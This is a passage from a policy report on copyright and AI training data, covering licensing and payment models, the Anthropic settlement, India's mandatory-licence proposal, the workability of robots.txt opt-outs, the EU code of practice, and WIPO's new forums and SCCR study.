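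The disagreement is about what counts as a substitute. If a chatbot repeats an article, readers no longer need the original, and few people at the Conversation would have defended that. If a music generator produces a new song in a familiar genre, it takes work from composers without copying any one of them. Human musicians do this too, and copyright permits it. Rightsholders can answer that no human musician first copies millions of recordings or produces thousands of songs a day. Judge Chhabria took the harm from this kind of competition seriously in *Kadrey*, though the plaintiffs there had not proved it.

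### Would licensing make AI more biased?

IFLA argued that limiting what developers may use makes biased systems more likely, and that the best remedy is to make as much material as possible available for training. The argument has some merit, because a developer who could use only out-of-copyright works would rely heavily on books about a century old, along with the prejudices in them.

A larger collection is not necessarily more balanced, however. Infojustice reported that only 3% of academic papers between 2011 and 2016 came from Latin America, so a developer who could copy every paper from those years would have a collection with the same imbalance. Licences can also supply modern and varied works, so the argument supports an exception only where developers cannot get licences at a reasonable price.

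### Who can afford to ask permission?

A duty to license may hurt small developers most, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and negotiations over more customers. IFLA cited the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, which had found that unclear permission for TDM reduced demand and left TDM to a few larger companies, while libraries and small firms stayed out.

The finding concerned uncertainty, so it counts against vague exceptions as well as licensing. Ross Intelligence shut down during Thomson Reuters' lawsuit against it, years before any court ruled on fair use. A clear exception would help a small company more than an uncertain defence would, but competition would still be unequal because the largest companies can afford far more computing power.

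### Ways to pay

Flynn, Carroll and colleagues noted in *WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property (IP) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2020) that a training set may contain millions of works with thousands of owners. They quoted the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argued that requiring permission on that scale would result in no payment for anyone and no new technology. Four kinds of payment came up at the Conversation, and they deal with this problem in different ways.

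| | Can the owner refuse? | Who sets the price? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct licence | Yes | Owner and developer | Too many owners |
| Collective licence | Yes, unless the law makes it mandatory | CMO and developer, or a public body | Works that no CMO represents |
| Levy | No | Usually the state | Loose link between payment and use |
| Share of revenue | Depends on the law or contract | The parties or the state | Deciding which revenue counts |

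Direct licences suit owners of large archives. They do not help a blogger whose posts are worth less than the legal fees for negotiating a licence, or a developer whose competitor owns the data. Thomson Reuters, for example, refused to license Westlaw to Ross because the two companies competed.

Collective licences were already on sale before chatbots became popular. The Copyright Clearance Center, an American licensing company, told WIPO in 2020 about a text-mining licence that covered almost 60 publishers and millions of scientific articles. The company said the licence also let customers' employees do some machine learning. This is good evidence against IFLA's view that licensing cannot work, at least for science, where ownership is more concentrated than on the open web and a few publishers own a great many articles.

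Flynn and colleagues also asked how collective licensing would work across jurisdictions, and whether the money would go to authors, publishers or the CMOs themselves. They worried that a CMO might charge for uses that copyright does not restrict, such as extracting facts.

The kind of levy that WIPO brought up at the ninth session might apply to AI chips or subscriptions. It is simple to collect, but a hospital that trained a model on its own scans could end up paying novelists whose work it had not used.

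A payment based on a share of revenue follows the developer's success more closely, and a company with no sales pays nothing. Polo-Jansen mentions AI revenue as a possible benchmark for fair compensation. The payment is easy to calculate for a company that sells only a chatbot, but harder for one that adds AI to a search engine or an office suite, because someone has to decide how much of the income came from the AI.

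Medical research may need a different principle. Love described the European Health Data Space, an EU system under which hospitals, companies and other holders must make health data available for approved purposes, including training medical AI. The duty covers data protected by intellectual property rights, with safeguards, and an authority must refuse access if it cannot deal with a serious risk to those rights. Holders may charge fees based on the cost of providing the data. These terms would be bad for a songwriter, but they may suit clinical data that public money or patients helped to produce.

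### Who gets the money?

Suppose a company with revenue of $1 billion has to pay 1% of it, $10 million, for 10 million works, an average of $1 per work. Suppose also that 100,000 of the works are books of 100,000 words each and the other 9.9 million are articles of 1,000 words each.

| Rule for dividing $10 million | One book | One article |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $1 | $1 |
| By number of words | About $50 | About 50 cents |
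| Equal shares among 1 million works whose owners file a claim | $10 | $10 |

A news publisher with a million articles would get $1 million under the first rule and about $500,000 under the second. Under the third, it could get all $10 million if nobody else claimed. A poet would want some measure other than length. Most individual authors would receive very little at this rate under any of the rules, so the percentage matters as well.

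The author may not receive the full amount paid for a work. Wolters Kluwer's *AI, Copyright, and the Future of Creativity* describes a proposal by Geiger, Scalzini and Bossi to give authors in the EU a right to remuneration that they cannot sign away, so a publisher could not take their share by contract. Christophe Geiger also co-wrote the 2020 call for wider research exceptions. The two positions are compatible because a law can permit copying and still require payment for some of it.

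### The Anthropic settlement and India's proposal

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books before legal fees. The settlement covered claims over pirated copies and included no licence for future training, so $3,000 is a poor guide to what such a licence would cost.

US damages law helps explain the amount. A court can award between $750 and $150,000 per work, with the highest sums reserved for wilful infringement. For 480,000 books, the total could range from $360 million to $72 billion. Flynn and colleagues had warned in 2020 that such damages could deter developers too much when a training set contains millions of works.

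Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, but the settlement covered only books that met certain conditions, including timely registration with the US Copyright Office. If every copy had counted, the average payment would have been little more than $200. Many foreign authors never register their books in the United States, so this condition probably excluded many of the European Writers' Council's members.

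In December 2025, a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawful access to. In return, the law would require developers to pay authors a share of their revenue once they put their systems on the market. A government-appointed body would set the rate, and a single organization formed by rightsholders would collect the money.

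The plan would spare developers millions of negotiations, and a start-up would pay nothing until it had something to sell. The plan would also remove rightsholders' right to refuse, which CISAC had asked for in 2023 and the Writers' Council regards as essential. An Indian novelist who did not want their work used to train a chatbot at any price would get a royalty but could not prevent the use.

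## Can opt-outs work, and what did WIPO do next?

For the eleventh session, in April 2025, WIPO turned from the legal arguments about TDM exceptions, which it described as well established, to whether exceptions with an opt-out were "practicable with today's copyright infrastructure". It asked Andrew Gass to answer for AI developers and Ed Newton-Rex for rightsholders.

### Both speakers said no

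Newton-Rex composes choral music and led development of a music generator at Stability AI. After leaving the company, Newton-Rex founded Fairly Trained, which certifies training data as fully licensed. PYMNTS reports that the two speakers disagreed sharply about ethics but mostly agreed that opt-outs were impractical.

Gass's reason was the volume of data. A developer would have to search trillions of words for every copy of an opted-out work, whatever its source, and Gass did not think anyone could build a tool to do this reliably.

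Newton-Rex doubted that most creators would ever hear of an opt-out scheme, and cited 2024 figures from Cloudflare, a company that provides network services to websites. More than a year after ChatGPT's release, 16% of the 100 most visited sites on its network blocked AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, as did 8.8% of the top 1,000. Lack of awareness may not be the only reason, since a shop, for example, may want chatbots to have information about its products. In July 2025, Cloudflare made blocking the default for new customers, which helps people who have never heard of opt-outs, but only if they run a website.

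Newton-Rex concluded that developers should train only on works whose owners had agreed to license them, which Gass rejected.

Gass's point about volume is a weaker objection to Newton-Rex's proposal than to opt-outs. To respect an opt-out, a developer has to recognize every copy of a reserved work in a mass of unidentified material. A developer who uses only licensed works can ignore that material, but has far less data to train on.

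### From the website to the training set

The most widely used opt-out is a robots.txt file, in which the owner of a website lists the parts that automated programs should not visit. Suppose a composer posts a new choral piece and wants to keep it out of AI training:

1. The composer adds an instruction to robots.txt. It can name particular crawlers or address all of them. If it names only some, the others may still come, and if it addresses all of them, search engines will stay away too.
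2. A crawler reads the file and leaves. The file is a request and cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. As WIPO's *AI and IP Infrastructure*, a 2026 factsheet based on the session, points out, developers choose whether to comply where no law obliges them to.
3. A developer assembles a training set, often partly from collections that other organizations made earlier. The new instruction does not remove a copy that someone saved last year.
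4. The piece also arrives from elsewhere. A choir has posted its recording on a video platform, and a singer has uploaded the score. The composer cannot change the robots.txt file on either site.
5. The developer trains the model. Deleting the piece from the training set no longer removes its influence on the model.

Newton-Rex's own compositions have the problem in the fourth step, because most recordings of them are on websites that Newton-Rex does not control.

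For the fifth step, WIPO mentions research on unlearning and on guardrails, which block prompts or outputs likely to infringe. A guardrail might stop a chatbot from printing a song's lyrics, but it would not remove the stored text at issue in *GEMA v OpenAI*.

Rightsholders can also act without the developer's cooperation. They can detect and block crawlers, put watermarks on public copies, or "poison" a picture with changes that people cannot see but that disrupt a model trained on it. None of these measures protects an unaltered copy on someone else's site. WIPO's internet treaties require member countries to prohibit circumventing technical protection, but it is still unsettled how that rule applies to AI crawlers.

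### Signals for places and signals for works

WIPO distinguishes location-based signals, which apply to a website or page, from work-based signals, which apply to a particular work. A work-based signal can be part of the file or an entry in a separate register.

| | Location-based signal | Signal in the file | Entry in a register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | Whoever runs the website | Whoever prepares the file | The rightsholder, if the register checks ownership |
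| Does it cover copies elsewhere? | No | Only if they keep the metadata | Yes, if the developer can match them |
| What goes wrong? | The rightsholder does not run the site | A platform strips out the metadata | The match fails, or the owner never registers |

Metadata, the information attached to a file, is easy to lose. Newton-Rex said that it can disappear when someone uploads a file to a new platform, and that metadata on a composition would not carry over to a choir's recording of it.

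A register avoids this problem if developers can identify a work from its content. For example, software calculates the International Standard Content Code from the file itself, so a developer can recalculate it for a copy without metadata. WIPO asks how consistent such identifiers are across copies and extracts. A single page of a novel is unlikely to produce the same code as the whole book. Two choirs singing the same piece also produce different recordings, although the composer's copyright covers both.

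Copies of one work can carry conflicting signals, a problem that WIPO raises without proposing a rule. Suppose a publisher opts an essay out of AI training, but another site hosts a copy marked as free for training. Following the more permissive signal would let a pirate cancel the publisher's opt-out, while following the stricter one would let a stranger block a use that an owner wants to allow. The conflict can be resolved only by a system that checks who owns the work, which costs money to run.

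Another question is how detailed an opt-out should be. An author might allow use for medical research but not for chatbots, or might want to set a price. A robots.txt file can turn away particular crawlers, but it has no standard way to express these terms.

### How many mistakes are acceptable?

Suppose a developer checks one billion files against a register, and 50 million of them are copies of opted-out works. A tool that finds 99% of those copies misses 500,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 950 million files, the developer loses 9.5 million files that nobody had opted out.

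The developer could easily do without 1% of the unreserved files. The 500,000 missed copies are a bigger problem, because Article 4 of the EU directive does not excuse copying a reserved work by mistake. Gass is therefore probably right that no developer can promise perfect compliance, but an imperfect filter would still keep 49.5 million copies out of training.

WIPO had also invited Google to the session to present YouTube's copyright tools, which match uploads against rightsholders' reference files on a large scale. Such a system does little for rightsholders who supply no reference files, so it would not solve the problem of creators who have never heard of opt-outs.

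### What counts as machine-readable?

The EU directive gives machine-readable means as the appropriate way to reserve rights in works available online, but it does not name a format. In 2024, the Council of the EU summarized member states' views on AI and copyright. Most governments that contributed considered the existing law sufficient, but governments most often wanted more clarity on how the TDM exception and its opt-out apply to AI training. Biga argues that opt-outs need clear criteria for validity and a standard machine-readable form.

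In the best-known case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued the non-profit LAION in Hamburg for copying a picture from a photo agency's website in 2021. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading. The trial court applied the research exception, so it did not have to decide whether the terms were a valid opt-out. It was inclined to think they were, because AI can now understand ordinary language.

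In December 2025, the appeal court also ruled for LAION but took a stricter view of the opt-out. It found that Kneschke had not shown that the technology available in 2021 could recognize the agency's terms as a reservation of rights. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

By the appeal court's reasoning, the same words might be a valid opt-out today, since current language models can read terms of use. That would help owners who don't know how to write a robots.txt file. But developers would have to interpret sometimes ambiguous terms on millions of sites, whereas checking a robots.txt file takes almost no computing.

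A robots.txt opt-out can also fail in court. The publishers who lost the 2024 Dutch case had blocked several AI crawlers by name, but not the defendant's.

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, three months after the eleventh session. WIPO had invited Céline Castets-Renard, a vice-chair of the working group on its copyright rules, to explain what was coming. Developers who sign the copyright chapter promise to:

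- use crawlers that follow robots.txt;
- respect other machine-readable signals, on the site or in the file, if a standards body has adopted them or if they are technically advanced and in wide use;
- leave paywalls and other technical barriers intact;
- exclude websites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent infringers;
- take steps against infringing outputs and give rightsholders a contact for complaints.

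Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. But the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for respecting copyright, including opt-outs. The Act's preamble says this applies wherever the developer trained the model. A company that trains in the United States therefore cannot ignore European opt-outs if it wants to sell the model in Europe, even though American copyright law governs the copying.

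The code makes robots.txt more useful in the second step above, because signatories have promised to follow it, but the code helps less with the third and fourth steps. The promise covers crawlers that a company runs or has others run for it. A crawler that finds the choir's recording on a video platform will follow the platform's instructions, not the composer's.

### Which works did the developer use?

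The AI Act partly meets rightsholders' request for records by requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's template, a large company lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content. The composer might learn from this list that the developer had scraped the choir's website, but not that it had kept the recording.

WIPO suggests an automated system that would answer queries about particular works. A composer would submit an identifier and learn whether the work was in the training set, and the developer would not have to publish the full list, which it may regard as a trade secret. The answer would depend on how accurately the system matched works, so a "no" might mean that the developer had a different recording.

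Attribution technology is meant to identify the works that contributed to a particular output, which could be a basis for paying their owners. This is easier when a chatbot looks up articles to answer a question, because the system can record which ones it retrieved. It is much harder for training, where billions of works together shape the model, and WIPO sees substantial challenges in working out how much any one of them contributed. For now, payment by attribution seems more realistic for retrieved articles than for training data.

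Licensing can avoid some of these problems because the developer receives the works from a known source. According to WIPO, owners can also offer things that scraping cannot provide, such as private archives, sharper images, or music with each instrument recorded separately. This gives developers a reason to pay even where an exception lets them copy the public version for free.

### Japan's private meetings

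Japan's training exception has no opt-out, but its government has brought creators and AI businesses together. The Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan* describes a network of 43 organizations, including creators, performers, media companies and AI businesses. The network had met six times, in private so that participants would speak openly. Participants explained to each other how developers use works and how creators might use AI, and discussed contracts for licences and data.

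One participant, the Japan Academic Association for Copyright Clearance, has begun to license works for use with AI. The office also mentions other partnerships between rightsholders and AI businesses. These results are modest, and the licences may be for companies that feed articles into AI tools, not for developers who train models. The office also does not show that the meetings led to the licences. Still, some licensing is happening in Japan, where developers can do much of their training without permission.

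### Two new forums without power to make rules

After the twelfth session, WIPO split the Conversation's work between two new forums, while member states continued to negotiate in the SCCR.

| | Who takes part? | What does it discuss? | What can it decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Forum on IP and AI | Governments, experts, civil society | Law and policy | Nothing binding |
| AI Infrastructure Interchange (AIII) | Technical experts; the public at an annual meeting | Identifiers, metadata, watermarks and other tools | No legal or policy standards |
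| SCCR | Member states, with observers | Copyright law and policy | It can commission studies, draft texts and recommend a treaty conference |

WIPO launched AIII on March 17, 2026. WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange* reports that more than 1,700 people registered for the launch. A group of specialists, the Technical Exchange Network, does the detailed work in members-only meetings held in English. Its tasks are to map existing tools and gaps, collect technical papers and agree on common terms. WIPO scheduled AIII's first annual public meeting for November 11, 2026, to present updates on this work.

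AIII could help with conflicting signals and incompatible registers, because solving those problems requires agreement among the people who build the systems. But it cannot make anyone adopt a solution. The International Publishers Association's *SCCR 47 Day 4 racing through the agenda* reports that WIPO presented AIII to the committee as an "incubator for dialogue".

In *From AI Policy to AI Infrastructure*, the Centre on Knowledge Governance objects that AIII was at work months before member states had a dedicated forum to discuss WIPO's overall direction on AI, and asks how far technical decisions will influence later policy. The concern is reasonable. If experts design a register that records only "yes" or "no" for each work, it will be of little use to a country that wants to exempt medical research and make music companies pay. AIII's lack of formal power reduces this risk, but companies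 may still adopt a convenient design before governments have chosen a policy.

The Global Forum met on November 9 and 10, 2026, and WIPO plans to hold it every year. Its themes included AI training, authorship, inventorship and the protection of human characteristics. In *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Wang (2026) writes that Daren Tang asked what intellectual property should protect in the age of AI, how the system could adapt faster, and how to create effective licensing and payment among creators, developers and the public. Participants broadly agreed that the system needed a new balance between incentives, competition, access and the public interest. Wang reports no decision, and developers and writers could both accept that general aim while still disagreeing about licences.

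### The SCCR's study

In December 2025, the SCCR asked WIPO's Secretariat for a study of AI training and copyright, covering policy and regulatory approaches as well as practice on authorization, enforcement and compensation. WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2025) records the condition that the study did not commit the committee to the work plan on copyright in the digital environment that the group of Latin American and Caribbean states had proposed. Member states could therefore support the study without agreeing to negotiate anything afterwards.

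Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, leads the study. In May 2026, he told the committee that the authors had been chosen. According to the International Publishers Association, he hoped to present the results at the next session. The committee also spent four hours that day discussing generative AI with 13 invited speakers. Officials from India, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam described their countries' plans. The South African publisher Brian Wafawarowa warned that a training exception could destroy the business of a company like his, which had moved from academic, legal and business books into educational and legal technology.

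WIPO's *Report on the Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR)* (2026) confirms that member states agreed to set aside time for a substantial discussion of the study at the session of November 30 to December 4, 2026. They also planned to share information about their own approaches to generative AI. In the first days after the session, there was no public account of whether Gervais presented the study or what it concluded.

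Any treaty on AI training would be a long way off. The committee still discusses AI training under "Other Matters" on its agenda. Limitations and exceptions have their own place on the agenda, but the chair's next paper on them is to focus on preservation, education and people with disabilities, not on text and data mining. Indonesia's proposal for a binding agreement on digital royalties met with mixed reactions in May. The committee has been discussing a treaty to protect broadcasters since 1998 and has yet to finish it.
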